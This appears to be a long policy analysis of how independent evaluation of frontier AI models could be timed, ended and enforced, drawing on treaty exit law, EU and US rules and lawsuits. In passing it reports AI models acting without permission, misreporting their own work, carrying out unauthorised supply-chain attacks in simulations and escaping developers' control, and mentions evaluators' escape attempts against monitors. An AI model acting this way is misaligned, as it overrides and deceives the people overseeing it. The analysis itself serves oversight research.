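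OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission or gave misleading accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet" the company's bar. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI plans to find out why the new model was worse in these respects and keep refining it. The UK's AISI had found that, in simulations, the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which compromise a target through software it relies on. But the reports attribute the decision on GPT-6.1 to OpenAI's own tests.

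OpenAI deserves credit for shelving GPT-6.1, since no regulator had ordered it to and Anthropic released a new model the same day. But outsiders are more useful when a developer restarts than when it stops. A company usually stops after an incident has made the danger obvious. It restarts when it judges the remaining danger acceptable, and by then each further day of waiting is expensive. METR and Redwood were already familiar with OpenAI's monitors, so OpenAI could have asked them to repeat the escape attempts before 1 October.

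### The dates set on 3 December

On 3 December the Trump administration met the companies that had signed the White House Accord and announced dates for some of the controls. CNA and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) both quote the White House statement, whose wording is firmer for some dates than for others.

| What the companies are to do | By | Wording |
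|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | "committed" |
| Have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim" |

The first three are commitments, although nobody can enforce them in court. The board review is only an aim, so a company whose directors meet in March will have missed the target but not broken a commitment.

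A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The four deadlines don't cover when the audit must begin or end, or when anyone outside the company will see the result. The auditor must be hired a month before the standards are due, so at first it may have nothing to audit against. If it helps write the standards in the meantime, it will later be judging its own work. The board committee has the same deadline as the standards, so directors could review the company's compliance on the day it adopts them, before anyone has had to follow them.

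The roadmap is a promise to announce further dates, but it could be the most useful item. If a company names the month in which each control will be working, outsiders can compare the plan with what happens, whereas if it writes only "in 2027", they can't tell that a control is late until the year is over.

The end of January is about four months after the signing of the accord. At the faster rate in the table, the length of tasks AI can complete will have doubled before the first board reviews are due.

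### Taking the dates out of the developer's hands

Evaluators with continuous access, which Charnock and colleagues prefer, don't have to wait for an invitation. They can examine a model while it trains and check a fix as soon as the developer makes it. But continuous access doesn't determine when findings are published, and it doesn't let evaluators delay a release.

If evaluators can't stay permanently, an agreed event can trigger an evaluation. Charnock and colleagues suggest events such as a major gain in capability, new tools for a model, a change to the monitors or a serious incident. Evaluators can't see most of these events, so they depend on the developer to report them promptly. The two sides may disagree about whether a gain was "major", and a serious incident triggers an evaluation only after the harm has occurred.

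The start of a large training run is harder to dispute. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that before such a run, companies announce when they expect it to begin and end, how much computing power it will use and how many weeks evaluators will have. Evaluators could then plan their work, and anyone could later check whether they got the promised weeks. Belfield thinks the paperwork would be light, because a company planning an expensive run already has this information.

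Developers may object that rivals could work out their launch dates and hurry to beat them. Belfield proposes weighing the commercial harm against the public benefit and, where necessary, giving the details only to trusted bodies such as the developer's home government. That helps a domestic institute more than a foreign one, because the institute that tests Tarn's models would have to rely on Tarn's government to pass on the dates.

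A minimum testing period would turn "up to 30 days" into "at least 30 days". Only days on which evaluators have working access should count, or a developer could use up the period by being slow to provide it. Changes to the model during the test are harder to handle. If they don't affect the period, evaluators may spend 29 days on a version that is never released. But restarting the period after every change would discourage developers from fixing flaws the evaluators found, because each fix would mean waiting another 30 days. A sensible compromise would restart the full period only after training that could make the model more capable, and allow a few days to retest a fix.

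The strictest remedy is to bar release by default until the evaluators' report is out. A bad report wouldn't block the model, but customers and governments would see it before they had to decide anything. Florida's attorney general has requested something similar in a lawsuit, a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI deploying new models without external safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Under this default, a developer has no reason to stall, because every delay postpones its own launch. But slow evaluators could hold up a launch, so they would need a deadline too, perhaps 45 days of working access, after which the developer could release the model with a notice that the report was unfinished.

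| Remedy | What the developer no longer controls | What it still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous access | When evaluation starts and how long it lasts | Release, and publication unless the contract covers it |
| Clock started by an event | When evaluation starts | Whether and how quickly it reports the event |
| Minimum testing period | How long evaluators have | When the period begins, as long as it ends before release |
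| No release until the report | The order of publication and release | Use inside the company |

None of these remedies deals with the end of the trial. A further clause could make the trial cover every model whose training began before the end date, however late the developer released it. Tarn would then gain nothing by waiting for the trial to expire before launching a finished model.

Models improve quickly, so evaluation results age and developers that wait to release fall behind. At the faster rate, if a developer held every finished model for six weeks while its rivals held none, the tasks its systems on sale could handle would always be about a fifth shorter than if it hadn't waited. It would be much more tempted to cheat than under a short test that couldn't delay a launch. Governments that want their companies to stay ahead also dislike delay. Trump called off the first planned signing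 of his June order because he didn't want the federal government to slow innovation.

Starting evaluations earlier avoids much of this burden. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can test saved versions of a model while training continues, without delaying the release. In early pilots, evaluators could supply the tests and let developers run them, but they would then have to trust developers to run them properly. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring already uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

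Security is a more serious objection. According to The Straits Times, AI companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. That is a good reason to control who enters and what leaves the building, but a weaker reason to control when evaluators come. Charnock and colleagues accept that surprise visits can burden a developer, which may need time to vet people and prepare devices, and might have to pause a large training run. But a developer could do the vetting and prepare the devices when the trial begins. METR and Redwood's researchers used devices that OpenAI issued and that never left its offices, so OpenAI could have kept them ready for an unannounced visit.

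Evaluators are also scarce. Suppose five developers each release a model every four months, and a proper review takes one team six weeks. That makes 15 models a year, and each team can complete eight reviews, so two teams are enough if the releases are evenly spaced. If all five developers launch in the same month, they need five teams at once. If three events in each model's life trigger a review, the total rises to 45 reviews a year, enough work for six teams. Developers are right that there may not be enough qualified people for the stricter remedies, but the shortage is also a reason for them to share their release dates early so evaluators can spread out the work.

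The better timetable might not have delayed Tarn's launch. If the institute had received the March model on the day Tarn's engineers began to use it, it could have tested the model for 30 days, spent two weeks settling redactions and published on 21 April. Tarn would have had 24 days to fix what the institute had found and let it retest the final version, and could still have launched on 15 May.

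## How participation ends

Suppose the institute's April report embarrasses Tarn, and Tarn's managers don't want another. They can let the contract expire if it has an end date, or give notice if it allows withdrawal. They might instead suspend Tarn's participation, which stops the testing but leaves the contract in place so that testing can resume. The contract might also end because it has achieved its purpose, for instance if both sides agree that models like Tarn's no longer need outside testing.

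One party's withdrawal ends a two-party agreement, but a treaty with many members normally continues without the one that left. Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties* that it continues even if membership falls below the number needed to bring it into force, unless the text sets a minimum. Negotiators who want everyone's duties to lapse when membership falls below a threshold, as they did in the earlier example of five developers, have to write that into the treaty.

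### The default rules

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. A state that ignores the treaty's conditions for leaving remains a party, and may be in breach if it stops doing what it promised. Tarn's contract would come under some country's contract law rather than the Convention.

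Article 56 covers treaties with no exit clause. A state cannot leave one unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and even then it must give twelve months' notice. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no state could leave the covenant. The UN Secretary-General held that North Korea needed every other party's consent, and Denmark refused. According to Helfer, North Korea appears to have accepted that it could not leave, since it sent the committee an overdue report in 2000.

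If an AI treaty has no withdrawal clause, it is unclear whether its nature would imply a right to leave. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock, who was drafting rules for the International Law Commission, proposed that states could leave such treaties if they covered scientific and technical cooperation, but not if they covered disarmament. The drafters disagreed about his categories, and Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not specify which kinds of treaty imply a right to leave. Under Waldock's proposal, states could leave a treaty for sharing test methods but perhaps not one that capped the training of AI models. If members later gave a testing body the power to block models, they might lose an implied right to leave without discussing it.

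A state can invoke Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks the most likely case under an agreement to limit AI is that a country outside it gets a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But researchers are already writing about that possibility, so a government would struggle to argue later that it was unforeseen. The same is true of unexpectedly fast progress in AI, so states that want a way out in these cases shouldn't rely on Article 62.

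Most negotiators don't rely on the default rules. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) finds that only about 6% of the sampled agreements had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or time limit.

### What earlier treaties provided

Finke surveyed nine treaties on weapons and the environment to see how an agreement limiting frontier AI might end. None of them lists conditions under which the treaty would have achieved its purpose and would end for all parties. Their terms on ending mostly cover a state that wants to leave early.

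| Treaty | Term | Notice required | Reasons required | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then open-ended | Two years | No | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made indefinite | Three months | Yes | North Korea, though others dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | Yes | The United States, in 2002 |
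| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Yes | Nobody |
| Vienna ozone convention, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No end date | One year, after the first four years | No | Nobody |
| START, on nuclear arms, 1991 | 15 years | Six months | Yes | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement, on climate, 2015 | No end date | One year, after the first three years | No | The United States, twice |
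| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | One year, or longer during a war | Yes | Nobody |

The Paris Agreement shows how a waiting period can slow an exit. President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave, but, as Huikuri (2023) notes, no member could begin to withdraw in the first three years, and the notice period added at least 12 months. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, 41 months after the announcement. Tarn would release ten models in that time. A developer would probably refuse to join a trial on such terms, though a government might accept them for a treaty it expected to keep.

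The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, a limit America's allies had demanded. The treaty required its members to decide then, by majority vote, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, and did not let them choose to end it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, which lost the states without nuclear weapons some leverage because they could no longer threaten the nuclear powers with a difficult renewal vote. Negotiators of a trial AI evaluation regime could similarly agree at the outset how members will vote at the end and what options they will have.

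North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. (Finke puts the notice period at six months, but the treaty's Article X sets it at three.) In January 2003 North Korea declared that it was leaving at once, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. It blamed hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. The United States and many other members don't recognise the withdrawal and consider North Korea in violation of the treaty. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

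If a state could pause its notice and resume it ten years later, the notice period would protect no one. Tarn could give its 90 days' notice, suspend it on day 89, and then be able to leave with one day's notice before any launch. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but it has no rule for a paused notice. A contract could close this gap by making the notice period start over if a party stops its notice.

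### Suspension in New START

New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years, and the two sides could extend it by up to five more. They extended it in early 2021. To withdraw, either side had to give three months' notice and describe the extraordinary events that had endangered its supreme interests.

In February 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in the New START treaty rather than withdrawing. It alleged that the United States was not complying, but promised to respect the treaty's limits on weapons. The treaty had no clause allowing suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid but could not make Russia admit inspectors. The treaty expired in February 2026, with its only extension already used.

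Russia suspended its participation, which avoided the notice period and kept open the possibility of returning. A developer could likewise suspend its participation in evaluations while still calling itself a participant. Some suspensions are reasonable, such as during a leak investigation, so banning them all would be too strict. A contract could allow suspensions of up to 30 days for stated reasons and treat any longer suspension as notice of withdrawal given on its first day, so that Tarn could not gain time by calling its withdrawal a suspension.

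### Five years, then new conditions

The agreement Finke has in mind would cap the computing power that developers may use to train a model. It would need conditions for raising the cap, which Finke judges by four criteria, listed here in Finke's order of importance:

1. Accuracy: the condition tracks whether AI has become safer, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper.
2. Preservation of sovereignty: states keep a plausible way out if they change their minds.
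3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition holds.
4. Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedent, but it is an inaccurate condition because it arrives whether or not AI is any safer. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness would be the most accurate condition, but experts might disagree for years about how much progress was enough. A period without AI accidents is easier to verify. However, somebody who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause an accident, and a period without accidents under the cap is weak evidence of what would happen without it.

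Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The cap would apply from the start and last five years, while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing it, which the members would have to approve. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. Finke models this on the Vienna ozone convention, under which states first committed to research and then agreed on restrictions two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order, putting restrictions first, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

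The plan makes it easier for states to sign before they agree on what would make AI safe. But a member that dislikes the cap can easily reject every proposed condition and every extension until the five years are over. Finke suggests requiring the consent of only some members. That would deal with a small holdout, but hardly with the United States or China.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 would end when conditions named in advance are met. Finke reports three of them: an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds cautiously. If all three are necessary and each independently has an even chance of being met within ten years, the chance of meeting all three by then is only one in eight. If members disagree about whether the conditions hold, the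 restrictions stay, so deadlock favours members that want to keep them, whereas under Finke's plan it favours those that want them to end. Finke adds that if a particular state has to join the global project, it can keep the restrictions in force by staying out. A government that doubted the conditions would ever be met would care a great deal about its right to leave.

An evaluation regime has no obvious point at which its purpose is complete, because each new model could be dangerous in a new way. A purpose condition makes more sense for a single duty. For example, the parties could agree to drop a test once it no longer distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones, and keep the rest of the regime.

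### Where four months comes from

Finke would also let a member leave because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. Finke considers a country outside the agreement that was well behind but has now bought enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit, and is starting to build a data centre for them. Finke reasons that members should have time to leave and stay ahead of that country, so the notice period should match the fastest data centre construction so far, which took four months.

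This works only if members notice the construction immediately. Suppose the outsider builds for four months and trains for one. Members that give notice on the first day are free after four months, train for a month, and finish at the same time as the outsider. If they don't notice the construction for two months, they finish two months behind. Finke assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent such a build-up, which makes late discovery quite likely. But the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months. The same reasoning could therefore support a notice period of anywhere from a few weeks to most of a year, depending on what members can see and how large a data centre the limit implies.

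Finke compares the proposed four-month notice period with data from *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010). Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements, so about 24 of them had shorter periods. According to Helfer, the study's random sample contained 142 agreements, 60% of which had exit clauses. That comes to about 86, so the percentile presumably leaves out the 56 agreements without exit clauses. Those agreements give states no express right to leave, and if Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties implies one, it requires a year's notice. If they are counted as slower to leave, only about 17% of the full sample allowed a faster exit than Finke's proposal.

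The sample is an imperfect guide, since most of its agreements were between two parties and they covered many subjects. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) cites Koremenos's later finding that treaties are more likely to have long notice periods when members are tempted to cheat. Members of an agreement to cap AI training would be strongly tempted, which suggests a period longer than four months. But the arms treaties that most resemble such a cap don't have long notice periods. START and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months, while New START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention required three. Four months is therefore ordinary for arms control, though short for treaties in general, but the comparison can't show whether it is long enough for AI.

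Evaluation doesn't stop a developer from building better models, so a participant rarely needs to leave quickly to keep up with outsiders. Its partners have more reason to want a long notice period. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) reviews the theory that a right to leave encourages states to join, because it protects them if circumstances change, while a long notice period prevents them from leaving suddenly to gain an advantage. But a four-month notice period would hinder Tarn little more than a 90-day one, because Tarn could still avoid a test by delaying its next launch a few days.

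A fixed number of days is therefore a poor safeguard. A better clause would let Tarn leave only after it had given notice and the institute had tested its next model, but would limit the wait to one year in case Tarn has no new model. An agreement in Law Insider's *Common use of Withdrawal Procedure Clause in Contracts* similarly requires its parties to "endeavour" to give 12 months' notice and to leave at the end of a compliance period. Tarn could satisfy that wording without much effort. A party that leaves because another has cheated should have a shorter notice period, since it may need to respond quickly.

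### What should outlast exit

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, rights and obligations that arose before a state leaves survive its exit, as they do when provisional application ends. The state also remains responsible for breaches it committed before its exit took effect. This principle is useful but too general for evaluation. The parties could argue about whether a half-finished report had created any rights, so they should list the duties that continue after a state leaves.

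Confidentiality after withdrawal is the easiest term to agree on, because Tarn will want its secrets kept. The agreement in Law Insider's library includes this term. Investment treaties often protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after a state leaves, but most facts about an AI system lose their commercial value much sooner. The institute could protect Tarn's ordinary trade secrets for perhaps three years and protect dangerous information, such as instructions for misusing a model, indefinitely.

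If confidentiality is the only duty that survives Tarn's exit, Tarn can suppress a bad report by leaving before it is published. The institute's right to publish should cover any finding based on evidence it collected before the exit took effect, even if it had not finished writing the report. The usual redactions would still apply. If Tarn will join a first trial only with a right to leave before publication, the institute should at least be free to publish the date Tarn left and which tests it had completed by then.

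A duty to preserve records matters because Tarn could otherwise delete the evidence. When Iran stopped implementing the Additional Protocol, inspectors were left with a gap in their knowledge that later access couldn't fill, and a developer could create a similar gap by erasing saved models and training logs. Saved models are cheap to store. One with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Logs of how staff used the model could be much larger, so the contract should specify which ones to keep. Tarn could hold the files itself if it gave the institute a cryptographic hash of each one, which would reveal any later changes. The duty should last long enough for investigators to use the files if the model causes harm, perhaps five years after the model's last use.

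Most treaties don't require a state to explain why it is leaving. Arms control treaties often do, but they usually let the state decide whether its reasons are good enough. The United States said it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and rogue states, and no other party could reject that reason. A duty to give reasons therefore doesn't prevent an exit, but it makes a false excuse riskier. If Tarn blames the institute's poor security, the institute can answer, and customers can see whether Tarn accepts another evaluator. The contract should let the institute reply in public and list any requests that Tarn left unanswered.

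### Expiry or renewal

Time limits are normal in international agreements. *(Re)discovering the continent* describes a random sample in which the typical agreement has a finite term, as do more than 80% of economic agreements. The parties still have to decide what happens if the term ends without a new agreement.

Automatic expiry favours a developer or state that would rather not be evaluated, because it can keep negotiating the next term until the current one runs out, without ever having to refuse. Finke also warns that an end date gives interested parties an obvious moment to lobby governments against renewal. A known final date can also weaken cooperation before it arrives, as the repeated game showed.

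Automatic renewal favours the evaluator, because Tarn must announce that it is leaving to stop the testing. But it can also help Tarn if the institute wants to improve the tests. Suppose the delay and effort of the current tests put a burden of 2 units a quarter on Tarn, and better tests would raise it to 5. Under automatic expiry, Tarn has no burden once talks fail, so stalling spares it 5 units a quarter. Under automatic renewal, the burden stays at 2, so stalling spares it 3. Renewal therefore reduces the reward for delay without removing it, and Tarn may let an outdated set of tests renew for years.

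The remedy is to let the institute update its tests within an agreed scope, without renegotiating the contract. Tarn would then gain nothing by stalling over better tests, and could escape them only by giving notice. Because the institute could also make the tests far more burdensome than Tarn had expected, Tarn would need some protection, such as a cap on the number of testing days.

For a first pilot, automatic expiry is probably still the better choice. A developer that has never worked with an evaluator may refuse an arrangement that continues unless it objects, and the evaluator may need to know when its staff will be free. After that, renewal should be the default. In either case, the contract should require Tarn to announce whether it will continue before it sees the institute's findings. If a trial ends on 31 December and the report is due on 30 September, the deadline for that announcement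 could be 31 August. Tarn might guess some of the findings from the evaluators' questions, but it would have to decide without knowing how bad the report was.

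## How commitments are enforced

Tarn could avoid a test without leaving the trial. It could announce on 31 August that it will continue for another term and then refuse to hand over its next model. Suppose the model is due at the institute on 1 January, two weeks before the launch, and Tarn's managers reply that they are too busy. Anyone who wants the model tested before customers get it has 14 days to persuade the managers to hand it over. After that, a sanction can punish Tarn but can't prevent the untested launch.

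| Sanction | Who must act | How fast | What it costs Tarn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The institute | A day | Some reputation |
| Contract claim | The institute, then an arbitrator or court | Weeks for an emergency order, often years for damages | Probably little, unless the contract names a sum |
| Consumer-protection law | A national or state authority | Months or years | An order to change its conduct, and perhaps penalties |
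| Regulation | A regulator with power over Tarn | Months for a fine | In the EU, up to 3% of yearly turnover |
| Loss of market access | The same regulator | Days or weeks in an emergency | Its sales in that market |
| Action by other states | Governments | 30 days under a rule like the one used against Iran | Trade, chips or access to others' results |

### Publicity

The institute can tell the press the same day, unless its contract forbids this, but doing so risks its relationship with Tarn. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that outside evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few companies, and an evaluator who embarrasses one of them may not get another invitation.

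The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper and three co-authors, 18 November 2026) provides the best evidence on what publicity achieves. It covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, which contain 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own frameworks.

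Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each of these, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and attributed it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86%. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

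The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, because a company counts as not having responded if it fixed a flaw quietly or announced the fix without saying who had found the problem. Even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, the other 77 would still be 43% of the significant findings, and outsiders couldn't tell which ones they were. Casper had also signed the evaluators' open letter and already favoured stronger rules.

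The study covers bad results, not refused access, and the public probably finds a refusal easier to ignore. Newspapers are more likely to report that a model helped a tester plan an attack than that an institute didn't get its two weeks, which Tarn can blame on a scheduling problem. Publicity is therefore a weak sanction by itself, though it can alert customers, courts and regulators. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently.

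### Suing on the contract

A court can award damages under Tarn's contract, but damages normally compensate for a loss, and the institute's loss is hard to estimate. If ten evaluators had nothing to do for two weeks, the institute might have wasted $80,000 in wages. The public's loss could be far greater, but the public isn't a party to the contract.

The institute would rather have an order to hand over the model. Under International Chamber of Commerce arbitration rules, an emergency arbitrator has 15 days from receiving the file to decide. Even if the institute filed on the day of the refusal, the order could arrive the day after the launch. A final award takes much longer, as the Yukos shareholders found, but courts in more than 170 countries will generally enforce one.

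The parties could instead agree in advance how much a party must pay if it refuses. English courts uphold such a sum unless it is out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. A court might therefore enforce a clause requiring Tarn to pay $10 million, even though the wasted wages came to much less.

### What Tarn told its customers

A promise with no legal force can become enforceable if a company repeats it to customers, because American law forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. If Tarn advertises that outsiders test every model before release, its refusal makes the advertisement false. The same could apply to a company that advertised its compliance with the White House Accord. A claim to consult outside experts "where appropriate" is much harder to prove false, which gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

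The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this law nationally, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and will probably look at harm to consumers from AI systems that escape control, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. In the latest reported step, in mid-October, the agency subpoenaed documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and planned to question top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. It had not yet accused the companies of breaking the law.

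For a first deception, the FTC usually obtains an order rather than a fine. The order can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. In 2011, for example, Facebook settled a case over its privacy promises by accepting an order that required independent privacy audits every two years for 20 years. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A similar order could require a developer to admit safety evaluators, but Tarn would make 24 releases in the eight years that separated Facebook's settlement from its fine.

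California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models. It also calls the testing a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give them details of all the incidents. The state says its subpoenas produced little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, even a legal demand may not quickly get evaluators the information they need.

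OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported after the filing that no court had ruled on the claims.

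The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. The two named defendants would owe a combined $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, but $5 billion if it counted a million misled users. The state is also asking for an injunction and for OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The injunction could do more for evaluation than the money, because a judge could require outside checks that OpenAI now accepts voluntarily.

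### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model for itself, but it doesn't enforce Tarn's contract with the institute. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work.

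The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes the access it may require, including to source code, model weights, hosting infrastructure and everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission may also require the developer to turn off logs that would reveal what the evaluators looked at. When choosing experts, it must consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, so Accenture would have difficulty qualifying to examine Anthropic. Apollo Research accepted much narrower terms at OpenAI because it had to negotiate them.

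Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation is one of the grounds, and the official text applies the 3% limit to it, although Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a maximum of 1%. For Tarn, 3% is about 11 days' revenue. If its revenue has tripled since the previous year, the fine is less than four days' revenue at the current rate.

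The Commission can't impose this fine before Tarn's launch, because it must first send Tarn its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. If fined, Tarn can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel the fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it has initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. If the EU provided a quarter of Tarn's revenue, losing all sales there for six weeks would cost about as much as the largest fine, and the loss would grow until Tarn complied.

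The European Commission says the rules apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It is less clear whether they apply to a model that a company is only testing. Constantin reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Act doesn't apply during testing, but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. On that reading, Tarn could refuse access to a model it used only internally until the model escaped and affected the EU market.

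The Commission has so far used its milder powers. It sent its first information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the Commission had learned of some of these incidents from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). By early December the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. That would be five or six months after the Hugging Face attack, longer than Tarn takes to release another model. Bloomberg also noted that the proceedings could worsen relations with the United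 States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

### American laws

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. This is much stronger than a pledge, because a developer can't drop the audit when a contract expires. But the developer hires the auditor, so it could replace one it disliked, and if it releases three models a year, a yearly audit could miss two of them.

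California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes their use of outside evaluators. It doesn't require an audit, but a developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. So if a developer's framework says that outsiders will test every model, the state's attorney general can enforce that commitment, although the developer can avoid this risk by promising less.

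New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act concerns disclosure more than access, so Tarn's refusal wouldn't necessarily violate it.

The New York law covers models that a developer builds, deploys or operates even partly in the state, and the California law doesn't exempt companies based elsewhere. A foreign developer that does business in either state may therefore have to comply, and the same is presumably true in Illinois. Penalties are harder to collect from a company with no American office or assets, since courts generally won't enforce another country's public penalties.

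The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. For a company with yearly revenue of $10 billion, the minimum fine is less than 4% of a day's revenue, so the ban would matter far more. The ban would also apply to foreign developers that wanted American customers. Unless Congress passes the bill, it lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

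Congress could also weaken enforcement by overriding the state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Snapback

If Tarn's government had promised other governments that its developers would admit evaluators, those governments could respond to the refusal by withholding their own test results, limiting chip exports or restricting trade in Tarn's products, much as the Montreal Protocol's members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals. They would first have to agree on a response, which would give Tarn's government time to divide them.

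Snapback is a rule that restores earlier penalties after a breach without a new vote to impose them. The best-known example comes from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The UN Security Council had lifted its sanctions on Iran, and Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring them back. Under Resolution 2231, if a participant in the agreement complained of significant non-performance, the sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could then ensure that the sanctions returned by vetoing that resolution.

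The United States tried to use the rule in August 2020, two years after leaving the agreement. Most Council members said it was no longer a participant and had no right to, and the Council took no action. France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in, invoked the rule on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue the relief got four of the nine votes it needed. Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, which also got four votes, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

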